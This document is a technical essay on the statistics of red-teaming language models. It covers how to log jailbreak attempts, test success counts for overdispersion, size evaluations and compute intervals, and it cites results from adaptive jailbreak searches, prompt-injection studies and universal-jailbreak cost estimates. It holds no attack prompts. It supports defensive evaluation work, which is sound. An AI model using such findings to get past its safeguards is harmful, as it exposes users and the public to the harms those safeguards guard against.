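The same reasoning applies to comparisons between types of harm. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech only because the red team wrote easier requests in that category. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were random samples of what users ask.

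### Attackers choose their prompts

The population rates above all assume that prompts are drawn at random, but real attackers look for prompts that work and copy them from each other. An attacker who knew the working prompts in the example would succeed on 20% of attempts, even though the population mean is 1%. A bound on the mean doesn't limit this attacker's success rate, however many prompts the evaluation samples at random.

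*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports much higher success rates for adaptive attacks than for static ones. Franco tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks, which rework a request in a fixed way, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). An adaptive search, which changes its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

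These percentages have different units, because each request got six static attempts but only one search, and a search can send many prompts. But even if all 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, they would cover only 1.0% of requests, and the search succeeded on at least eight times as many. An evaluator with only the static results could reasonably bound the success rate of static attacks, but not of adaptive ones. The 95% upper bound would be 0.20% per attempt, or 0.25% if the six attempts on each request always had the same result.

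*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (2026)* reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. For one small model, the highest ASR, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

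A population mean does limit how common strong prompts can be. If μ is 1%, at most 2% of prompts can work at least half the time, since a larger share would push the mean above 1%. The mean also limits the success of attackers whose choice of prompts differs only moderately from the evaluator's. If they choose no prompt more than c times as often as the evaluator would, their average success rate is at most cμ. The attacker who knows the working prompts in the example has c = 20 and reaches this limit of 20%. The limit is weak when c is very large, as it could be for a prompt that thousands of people copy from a forum.

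Defenders of these bounds can reply that a bound applies to a stated attack process, which can be an adaptive search instead of a choice from a fixed list. An evaluator can run the search on a random sample of requests and bound the share it breaks. The evaluator might then report, with 95% confidence, that this search with this budget would break at most 10% of requests of this kind. Each run of the search counts as one attempt, however many prompts it sends. If each request gets one independent run, the ordinary binomial bound is valid again.

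*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* takes a related approach and estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack that worked across every tested domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated a cost of more than $14,000. FAR.AI says this result is "not a certificate of safety", because the figures assume a low-effort attacker using its toolkit. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

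When attackers choose their prompts, a lower bound on the success rate for randomly sampled prompts is more informative than an upper bound. An attacker who chooses well should do at least as well as one who picks at random, so the lower bound still applies, but a low upper bound doesn't show that a skilled attacker will rarely succeed. *BEAVER (2025)* used 300 sampled prompts per task to estimate how much of a stated distribution of prompts was risky. In its privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

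The stated process also has to resemble what real attackers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a model's safeguards keep risk below a threshold. The argument depends on a representative set of harmful requests and on red-team members who are, on average, more capable than the novices they stand in for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It adds that more research is needed on how the difficulty of a jailbreak relates to overall risk.

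Jawad and colleagues certify upper bounds on the attacks their filters miss, but they say that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate a certificate and that the bounds do not cover adaptive attackers. New attack methods can also appear after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although finding them is taking more expert time for some models. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, and ask developers to forecast the risk at least a month ahead so they have time to respond.

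## Recording attempts and testing the counts for overdispersion

An evaluator needs a success count for each prompt to measure how much prompts differ. If a red team makes 50 attempts on each of ten prompts and records only that 20 of the 500 succeeded (an ASR of 4%), the VMR could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

### What the log should hold

Each attempt needs its own row, with at least these fields:

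| Field | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Which attempts used the same text, and which harmful request it came from |
| Attempt number | Whether success became more or less likely as attempts went on |
| Attack configuration | Whether the prompts differed or only the settings of the attack |
| Attacker or session | Which attempts shared a person, a conversation or an automated search |
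| Stopping rule | Whether attempts are missing because an earlier one succeeded |
| Judge verdict | Which responses counted as successes, and under which version of the judge |

Nguyen and colleagues would also keep every response, failed calls and retries, and any output the judge could not interpret. These details can change the result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91% of the attempts in a matched comparison and Fable 5 to 56%. The adaptive search had a much lower ASR against Fable 5, but its success rates among answered attempts were nearly equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Most of the gap came from how often each model answered, which nobody could have seen without a record of the empty responses.

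### The dispersion test

NIST's *Index of Dispersion* uses that name for the VMR. The statistician R. A. Fisher devised a test of whether it is further above 1 than chance would explain. For K prompts with the same number of attempts each, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean count, ȳ.
2. Subtract ȳ from each prompt's count, square the result, and add up the squares.
3. Divide the sum by ȳ to get D = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/ȳ.
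4. Compare D with the chi-squared distribution on K − 1 degrees of freedom.

The chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of K − 1 independent standard normal variables, and its mean is K − 1. One degree of freedom is lost because ȳ is calculated from the same counts. D also equals K − 1 times the VMR, and R Documentation's *fpois* defines D this way. The p-value is the probability that a variable with this chi-squared distribution exceeds D.

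Suppose the ten prompts succeeded 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 17 times. The mean is 2. The seven zeros contribute 7 × 4 = 28 to the sum of squared deviations, the prompt with one success adds 1, the prompt with two adds nothing, and the prompt with 17 adds 225. Dividing the total, 254, by the mean gives D = 127. If the counts were Poisson, D would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time with nine degrees of freedom. The VMR is 127/9, or about 14.

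The binomial version replaces the Poisson variance with the binomial one. If prompt i got nᵢ attempts and p is the pooled ASR, the statistic is

X² = Σ(yᵢ − nᵢp)² / [nᵢp(1 − p)]

It also works when prompts got different numbers of attempts. Here the denominator is 50 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 1.92 for every prompt, so X² is 132. Dividing by K − 1 gives Lexis's Q, which is 14.7, and since Q estimates 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

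ρ ≈ (Q − 1)/(n − 1) = 13.7/49 ≈ 0.28

The usual interval around the 4% rate is therefore far too narrow for new prompts.

The counts are clearly overdispersed, but the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on one prompt. Without that prompt, D is 12, below the 5% threshold of 15.5 for nine prompts, and the estimate falls to about 0.01. An evaluator who hadn't picked that one prompt would have seen little sign of overdispersion.

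*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports such lopsided counts from up to 100 attempts on each harmful request. Some requests succeeded nearly every time, a long tail succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded. A single beta distribution could not describe this pattern, so the paper's model adds a separate group of requests with no chance of success.

The Poisson version can fail when success rates are high. Khurodze and Roberts (2025), in *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution*, simulated samples of 100 counts. A variant of Fisher's test was good at detecting negative binomial counts but had little power against a beta-binomial distribution with ten attempts and α = β = 4. Those counts have a ρ of 0.11, yet their mean and variance are both 5, as in a Poisson distribution, because the differences in θ double the variance and the factor 1 − μ halves it. The binomial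 version corrects for that factor, so for 100 such counts X² would average about 198, well above the 5% threshold of 123.

### When successes are few

With very few successes, D can take only a few values. If the ten prompts produce a single success, D is 9 whichever prompt it falls on. If they produce two, D is 18 when both fall on the same prompt and 8 otherwise. If the prompts had identical success rates, both successes would fall on the same prompt 10% of the time, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate would raise a false alarm twice as often as it should.

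With three successes, D passes the threshold only if all three fall on one prompt. Even if one prompt accounts for 80% of successes in the long run, all three will fall on it just 51% of the time. With five successes, the test would detect such a prompt 94% of the time.

A simulation can correct the false-alarm rate. The evaluator randomly assigns the observed number of successes to the 500 attempts, calculates D, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the simulated D is at least as large as the observed D. This gives a valid p-value, but three successes still provide very little information.

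Retrying the prompt that worked is more useful. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeded. If every prompt had a 0.2% chance per attempt, another 50 attempts on the successful prompt would produce two or more successes less than 1% of the time. If they produce ten, the prompt is clearly unusual. The evaluator should leave these retries out of the ASR, because the prompt was chosen for them only because it had succeeded.

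If retries are impossible, the evaluator can use an estimate of ρ from a similar evaluation and check how much the conclusions change over a plausible range of values. A non-significant test for overdispersion is a poor reason to set ρ to zero.

### Real counts by harm category

Franco ran the adaptive search only once on each harmful request, so the results can show differences between groups of requests but not how much individual requests differ. The counts below are the numbers of requests on which at least four of five judges confirmed a success.

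| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 79 (8.0%) | 81 (8.2%) |
| Privacy and data | 24 (4.8%) | 6 (1.2%) |
| Physical safety | 59 (6.7%) | 30 (3.4%) |
| Criminal and economic | 117 (11.5%) | 30 (2.9%) |
| Cybersecurity | 83 (11.4%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Information and politics | 29 (5.4%) | 39 (7.3%) |
| Content and culture | 47 (8.8%) | 30 (5.6%) |
| Intellectual property | 10 (3.3%) | 3 (1.0%) |
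| Advice and decisions | 80 (5.0%) | 94 (5.9%) |
| Child safety | 139 (18.6%) | 76 (10.2%) |

The size of each category follows from its counts and rates. The binomial test then gives an X² of about 172 for Opus 4.8 and 142 for Fable 5, both well above the 5% threshold, which is again 16.9. But ρ is only about 0.02 for both models, so knowing a request's category helps little in predicting whether the search will break it. The statistics are so large only because each category contains hundreds of requests.

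The overall ASR therefore depends on the mix of categories. For Opus 4.8, a red team would have measured 18.6% if it had tested only child safety and 3.3% if it had tested only intellectual property, compared with 8.5% overall. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 overall but worse in three of the ten categories. An evaluator who cares about exactly these ten would do better to report a rate for each and weight the rates by expected use than to treat the categories as a random sample.

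### Attack settings, instructions and stopping rules

Successes can also cluster because of how the red team worked. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine settings of one automated attack on 100 requests. Against the model Mistral-7B, the ASR ranged from 17% to 69%, with a mean of 39.7%. Three of the settings, with ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%, together broke 88% of the requests. Given only those three rates, the combined share could have been anything from 69% to 100%, so a red team must record which requests each setting broke to calculate it. A second attack with 36 settings had a mean ASR of 16% and a best of 81%, but every request broke under at least one setting.

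If each prompt gets a different setting, the dispersion test cannot separate the effects of the prompts from those of the settings. The evaluator can avoid this by trying every setting on every prompt, or by assigning settings at random.

Many settings are also near-copies of each other. *AI Security Leaderboard* corrects for this by measuring how many building blocks two candidate jailbreaks share, leaving out those common to all candidates. For equally weighted candidates, the effective number is the square of their number divided by the sum of overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each candidate's overlap of 1 with itself. Ten candidates that each overlap by half with every other one count as 100/55, or about 1.8. This is the design-effect correction with overlap in place of ρ. Overlap is only a stand-in, since two jailbreaks can share most of their building blocks and still work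 on different requests.

The instructions given to a red team also affect the ASR. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real instruction templates into 45 versions and had the same attacker model follow each of them. The ASR was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. After accounting for the measured features, the variance between templates was only 0.021 in log-odds, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.003 at an ASR of about 17%. But each template had over 4,000 attempts, so even this ρ would multiply the variance of the estimated ASR by about 13 when generalising to new templates. The estimate of ρ is itself very uncertain because it comes from only five templates.

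Adaptive attempts are not independent, because each one builds on earlier responses. It is therefore useful to calculate the share of still-unbroken prompts that break at each attempt. With identical prompts and independent attempts, this share stays constant. If prompts differ, it falls, because the weak prompts break early and drop out. If the attacker learns, it can rise. In the nine-setting experiment, the mean ASR against Mistral-7B was 20%, 40% and 59% with one, two and three rounds of refinement. These figures imply that 20% of unbroken requests broke in the first round, 25% in the second and 32% in the third, so refinement probably helped. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 31%, 37% and 23%. These shares may reflect both attacker learning and differences between prompts, but the counts are not enough to separate the two effects.

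If a red team stops working on a prompt after its first success, no count can exceed 1, so the dispersion test won't detect overdispersion however much the prompts differ. The pooled ASR also becomes misleading. Suppose half of the prompts work on 50% of attempts, the other half on 1%, and the red team makes up to 50 attempts per prompt. The mean success probability is 25.5%, but the pooled ASR is 3.4% because the strong prompts use two attempts on average and the weak ones about 40. The simplest remedy is to complete all the planned attempts on every prompt. If that is impractical, the evaluator should record when each prompt stopped and fit a model for the number of attempts until the first success.

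### Mixed models for prompts and people

When attempts share prompts, people and models in overlapping ways, a single dispersion test is no longer enough. A mixed model can estimate several sources of variation at once. For attack results it usually takes the form

log[θ/(1 − θ)] = fixed effects + u(prompt) + v(participant)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The fixed effects are differences the evaluator wants to estimate, such as those between target models. The random effects u and v come from normal distributions with mean zero, and their variances measure how much prompts and participants differ.

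Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used such a model. Their 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. Four models each answered every prompt once, giving 2,904 responses. Another 17 people rated the responses for harm without knowing which model had written them, and produced 47,408 ratings.

Differences between prompts clearly mattered more than differences between participants, with estimated variances of 3.67 and 0.43 (standard deviations of 1.92 and 0.66). If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation stronger succeeds 43% of the time and one a standard deviation weaker succeeds 1.6% of the time. For participants, the same one-standard-deviation differences give success rates of 18% and 5%.

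It is less clear who the participants were. Van Doren and Ford call them annotators in the main text, so the 0.43 probably measures how strict the raters were. If so, the study doesn't estimate how much red-teamers differ in skill. An evaluator who wants that estimate has to include who wrote each prompt as a random effect. This works best if several people attack the same requests, since otherwise a high success rate could reflect either a skilled attacker or easy requests.

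The prompt variance isn't an estimate of ρ for repeated attempts either. The size of the log-likelihood shows that the statistical model treated each rating as an observation, but the 16 or so ratings of a response are repeated judgements of one attempt. The model has no random effect for each response, so it treats these ratings as more independent than they are, which probably makes the differences between the target models look too certain.

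*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) argues that when questions come in clusters, a comparison of models needs one random effect for the cluster and another for the question within it, because most of the gain in precision comes from giving every model the same questions. For a red team, a cluster might be a basic attack idea, and each question would be one wording of it.

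Mixed models also produce success rates that are easy to misread. Van Doren and Ford report an estimated probability of 6.7% for GPT-4o, although 19% of its responses were harmful. The 6.7% is the estimate for a typical prompt, with both random effects set to zero. Averaging over the estimated spread of prompts and participants raises it to about 16%, because strong prompts raise the average more than weak ones lower it. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same averaging raises the estimate from 2.8% to about 9%, compared with a measured rate of 11%. A developer who reported the typical-prompt figure as the ASR would make both models look much safer than they were.

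### Judge errors in repeated attempts

Even a rare judging error becomes likely over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of failures, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of f = 1% and K = 50, for which the chance is 39.5%. In the ten-prompt log, such a judge would make about five false alarms in 500 attempts. The prompts with one and two successes might therefore never have worked, but false alarms of this kind could not plausibly explain the prompt with 17 successes.

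If the judge's errors are independent, they scatter over the prompts and make the counts look more like a Poisson process, while errors that recur on the same prompt make the counts look more overdispersed. For example, if a model always answers one request with a harmless story that the judge mistakes for real instructions, every attempt on that prompt will be logged as a success. More attempts won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to read the responses. Reading 20 successes takes about an hour, and reading a random sample of the failures will show whether the judge also misses real successes.

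Judges disagreed widely about repeated attempts in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. A refusal-phrase rule counted at least one response as a success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. If the language-model judge had wrongly flagged just 0.7% of failures at random, it would have reached 50% even if no request had ever worked. The manual reading suggests that most of the successes the language-model judge counted were real, but a best-of-100 result can be trusted only if the judge very rarely flags a failure as a success.

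No judge was consistently the strictest. For one attack, the classifier labelled none of the 150 cases a success, while the language model labelled 56 as successes. The language model was also used to help build some of the other attacks, so its judgments might have favoured them. A separate judge for the final verdict would be safer.

With a panel of judges, researchers can test how much the results depend on the threshold. In a matched comparison of 15,652 attempts per model, Franco varied how many of five judges had to agree.

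| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, but the order of the other two models depended on how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one judge was enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when at least three had to agree. A different attacker model attacked Fable 5.1, which makes its rates harder to compare with the others. The panel saw only responses that an automated scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. Even the unanimous rates may therefore leave out some real jailbreaks.

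## Setting the numbers of prompts and attempts, and computing the interval

To bound the mean rate in the population, a red team has to choose K, the number of prompts, and n, the number of attempts on each. With an estimate of ρ, it can work out in advance how precise each combination will be and which is cheapest.

### Effective attempts and their ceiling

If the red team draws its prompts at random, the ASR has variance μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(nK). If it had tried N different prompts once each, the variance would have been μ(1 − μ)/N. The two are equal when

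N = nK / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This N is the number of effective attempts. Dividing the top and bottom by n gives N = K/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, so N approaches K/ρ but never exceeds it.

In the earlier mixture, where 5% of prompts work on 20% of attempts, ρ is about 0.19. A red team that makes 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts gets 500 effective attempts out of 10,000. With a million attempts in total on the same 100 prompts, it would get 521.

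In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. A second attempt on each question cuts the variance by a third and six attempts cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

The ceiling can rule out a design before anyone collects data. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple check that a study needing N independent observations must have more than Nρ clusters. Its example is a trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, the trial would have needed 385 women per arm if their outcomes were independent. With a ρ of 0.005, two teams per arm would pass the check. With a ρ of 0.07, each arm would need 27 teams, so the trial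 would fall short however many women each of its 20 teams recruited.

### How many prompts a margin of one point needs

Suppose a red team expects a rate near 5% and wants a 95% margin of one percentage point. It needs

N = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

effective attempts. The number of prompts is then K = N[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The table uses two values of ρ from earlier sections: 0.062, from the altered-letter attack on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.28, from the ten-prompt log.

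| Attempts per prompt | Prompts, ρ = 0.062 | Total attempts | Prompts, ρ = 0.28 | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 2 | 969 | 1,940 | 1,168 | 2,340 |
| 10 | 284 | 2,840 | 642 | 6,420 |
| 100 | 130 | 13,000 | 524 | 52,400 |
| Unlimited | 113 | | 511 | |

Repeating each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but most of the reduction comes from the first few repeats. With a ρ of 0.28, going from ten attempts per prompt to 100 reduces the number of prompts by 118 but requires 46,000 more attempts in total. A margin of half a percentage point would require four times as many prompts in every row.

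Many public prompt sets are too small for this. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that commonly used jailbreak sets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often test only a subset, in one case 40. At a rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.28, the margin can't fall below 2.3 points with 100 prompts or 3.6 points with 40, even with unlimited attempts.

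Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, which has a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They say the real uncertainty is probably much larger, because models' answers vary randomly and real attacks differ from the prompts in the set. The first reason is doubtful when each prompt is tried only once, since the binomial variance already includes that randomness. The second is sound, and no formula for the interval corrects for it.

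The table also assumes an unlimited supply of prompts. If only a fixed list of P prompts matters and the red team tests K of them, the variance from differences between prompts is multiplied by 1 − K/P. Testing 100 prompts from a list of 400 removes a quarter of it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared predicted and measured variation in scores on two AI benchmarks and found that leaving out this correction made the predictions wrong by 13% to 35%. The unlimited assumption is right for most safety claims, because attackers aren't confined to the evaluator's list.

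### The cheapest number of attempts per prompt

Let c₁ be the cost of a new prompt and c₂ the cost of an attempt, including the judge. The evaluation costs K(c₁ + nc₂). Multiplying this by the variance cancels K and leaves something proportional to

(c₁ + nc₂)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only two terms of this product depend on n. One is nc₂ρ, which grows with n, and the other is c₁(1 − ρ)/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of attempts per prompt is

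n = √[(c₁/c₂)(1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose an expert charges $5 to write and check a prompt, and an attempt costs 5 cents. With a ρ of 0.062, the formula gives 39 attempts per prompt. The red team then needs 157 prompts for a one-point margin and pays about $1,090. For the same margin, it would pay about $9,200 with one attempt per prompt, $1,560 with ten and $1,300 with 100.

The total cost changes little when the number of measurements per subject is near its best value. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies the same formula to a medical study in which each subject costs 60 and each measurement 10, and gets a best value of 3.74. The study would cost 8,640 with three measurements per subject, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five, but 12,180 with only one.

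A wrong guess at ρ therefore has little effect on the choice of n, but it can make K badly wrong. If the true ρ in the $5 example is 0.28, the best design has 16 attempts on each of 593 prompts and costs about $3,440. Staying with 39 attempts per prompt and buying enough prompts to keep the one-point margin would cost only 10% more. But if the red team also stays with its 157 prompts, its margin will be 1.9 points.

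When a program can write new prompts almost for free, the formula recommends a single attempt on each. The drawback is that such a log contains no information about ρ, so it is worth repeating at least some of the prompts. (Predicting what a persistent attacker achieves also takes more repeats than estimating the mean rate.)

### Getting ρ from a pilot

Lexis's Q from a small pilot with several attempts per prompt gives an estimate of ρ, as it did for the ten-prompt log. Survey statisticians similarly calculate ρ from the design effect. Kish (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, spells the result "roh" as a reminder that it is an average calculated after the survey.

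A pilot with few prompts estimates ρ very imprecisely. For the ten-prompt log, a 95% interval from the beta-binomial likelihood (explained below) runs from about 0.07 to 0.78. If the red team used this log to plan an evaluation with ten attempts per prompt, it would need about 300 prompts at the lower end of the interval and about 1,460 at the upper end.

More attempts on the same prompts would not narrow this range much. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2023) collects estimates of ρ from medical trials. One trial had 935 patients but only six clusters. Its ρ for whether staff followed the transfusion policy was 0.12, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.33.

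Qiu measured how much the size of a pilot matters, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many versions. Qiu used the pilots to predict how much the score would vary if 100 problems came from ten templates instead of 100 templates. The prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20% with pilots of six original questions, and from −11% to +16% with 15. Qiu recommends using at least 15 questions.

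A pilot of 15 prompts is probably too small for jailbreaks. The maths problems had a ρ of about 0.74, and a pilot of 15 questions contained plenty of both successes and failures. If only 5% of jailbreak prompts ever work, a pilot of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them, and it will then show no variation between prompts. A pilot needs 59 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that works.

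Logs from earlier models can serve as a pilot, with no new runs needed. Qiu tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using published results for 129 AI systems. Results from three systems predicted another system's variation with a median error of 1%. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the systems, so the prediction could be far off for any one of them. A red team has even more reason for caution, because a new safeguard may change ρ as well as the mean rate.

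The pilot and the main evaluation must also use different underlying requests, so a red team that rewords each harmful request in several ways should keep all versions of a request in one part or the other. In Qiu's first analysis, no template appeared in both parts of the data, but many of the original questions did, because each question had produced several templates. The overlap hardly affected the results for single attempts, but it may have made a correction for best-of-16 scores look better than it was.

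When ρ is uncertain, it is safest to plan for the highest plausible value. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, recommend a design that is large enough for every value in the plausible range. In their example of a school exercise trial, about 750 pupils were enough for three of four combinations of ρ values in the two arms, but not when both values were at their highest.

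### Widening the usual interval

The simplest correction multiplies the usual standard error by the square root of the VMR, or of Q for binomial counts. The Poisson version, called quasi-Poisson, needs only the count for each prompt, but both it and the quasi-binomial model suit logs with equal numbers of attempts per prompt.

Clustered standard errors also work when the numbers differ. If prompt i had yᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts and p is the pooled ASR, the standard error is

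√[Σ(yᵢ − nᵢp)²] / Σnᵢ

The formula adds up each prompt's deviations from the overall success rate before squaring them, so successes concentrated on a few prompts produce a larger variance than the same number spread across many. When every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the formula gives the same answer as VMR scaling once the evaluator multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), a common correction for small samples. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors from logs of repeated attempts.

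Unequal numbers of attempts per prompt make the pooled ASR less precise. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues replace n in the design effect with (1 + cv²)n̄, where n̄ is the average number of attempts per prompt and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by n̄. If the average and standard deviation are both 50 and ρ is 0.28, the design effect rises from 14.7 to 28.7, which roughly halves the effective number of attempts.

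Both corrections can fail badly with few prompts. The evaluator has to estimate the spread between prompts from those same few, and if the strongest ones are missing from the sample, both the ASR and its margin will be too small. In a sample of ten prompts from the 5% mixture, there is a 60% chance that none ever works, in which case the ASR and its standard error are both zero.

Even with 100 prompts and 100 attempts on each, the clustered 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in about 12% of evaluations instead of 5%. Most of these failures happen when the sample contains only one or two working prompts instead of the expected five.

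Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues recommend two adjustments for small studies. With fewer than about 40 clusters, they replace the normal multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution, which allows for error in the estimated spread. For a single set of ten prompts, the t-distribution has nine degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.26. For proportions below 10%, they use a version of Wilson's interval.

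### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the log. The evaluator picks K prompts at random from the K in the log, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts on each. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the resulting ASRs form the interval. The evaluator must draw prompts rather than single attempts, because drawing attempts would again assume that they are independent.

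Resampling can't add prompts that aren't in the log. In Qiu's experiment on the maths problems, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time when the 100 problems came from 50 templates, but only 85% of the time when they came from ten templates. On the programming tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories. With one repository, they never contained it, because every resample was identical.

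Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from a pilot worked better. It brought the figure to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems, and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks. The pilot provided information about differences between templates that ten templates could not. A red team with a short list of prompts but good logs from similar evaluations should therefore probably estimate ρ from those logs.

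### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

An evaluator can also fit the beta-binomial model to the counts instead of adjusting a standard error. For each possible mean rate μ, the evaluator finds the ρ that makes the observed counts most probable and records the resulting log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every μ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This interval can be lopsided, as it should be for a low rate, and it allows for the uncertainty in ρ. However, it assumes that success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, which a few prompts can't test, and the 1.92 cut-off is a large-sample approximation.

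A Bayesian version starts with a prior, a distribution over the values of μ and ρ that are plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such a model on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual normal intervals when there are many independent observations. Even with 100 independent questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, but Wilson's interval did well.

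With clustered questions and little data, both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals were too narrow. Of the methods tested, only the Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size, partly because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that did not match the prior on model performance, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. They don't give a number of questions above which the normal formula becomes safe.

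*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a broader framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its hierarchical models can estimate differences between AI models, subject areas and individual tasks at the same time. When a group has little data, its estimate moves towards those of similar groups, which makes the results more stable. Luettgau and colleagues say this works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

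In one test, Luettgau and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model predicted these results better than a binomial one, and the researchers recommend it for agent evaluations. Jailbreak logs often have the same pattern, so the recommendation probably applies to them too.

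The choice of prior matters most when there are few prompts. Both papers put a prior on α + β, the sum that determines ρ in the beta-binomial model. The prior median corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59 for Bowyer and colleagues and 0.13 for HiBayES. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the HiBayES figure covers only the variation left after other effects, such as task difficulty. But an evaluator who copied either default into a ten-prompt analysis would make a strong assumption about how much jailbreak prompts differ.

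### The ten-prompt log

The ten-prompt log has 500 attempts and 20 successes, 17 of them on one prompt. Its design effect is 14.7, so the 500 attempts give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The 95% intervals for the mean rate on new prompts are as follows.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Poisson, ignoring differences between prompts | 2.4% to 6.2% |
| VMR scaling or clustered errors, normal multiplier | −2.6% to 10.6% |
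| VMR scaling or clustered errors, t multiplier | −3.6% to 11.6% |
| Bootstrap of whole prompts | 0% to 11.0% |
| Wilson with 34 effective attempts, t multiplier | 0.7% to 19.3% |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.8% to 20% |
| Bayesian, priors from Bowyer and colleagues | 2% to 26% |
| Bayesian, HiBayES prior on α + β | 1% to 19% |

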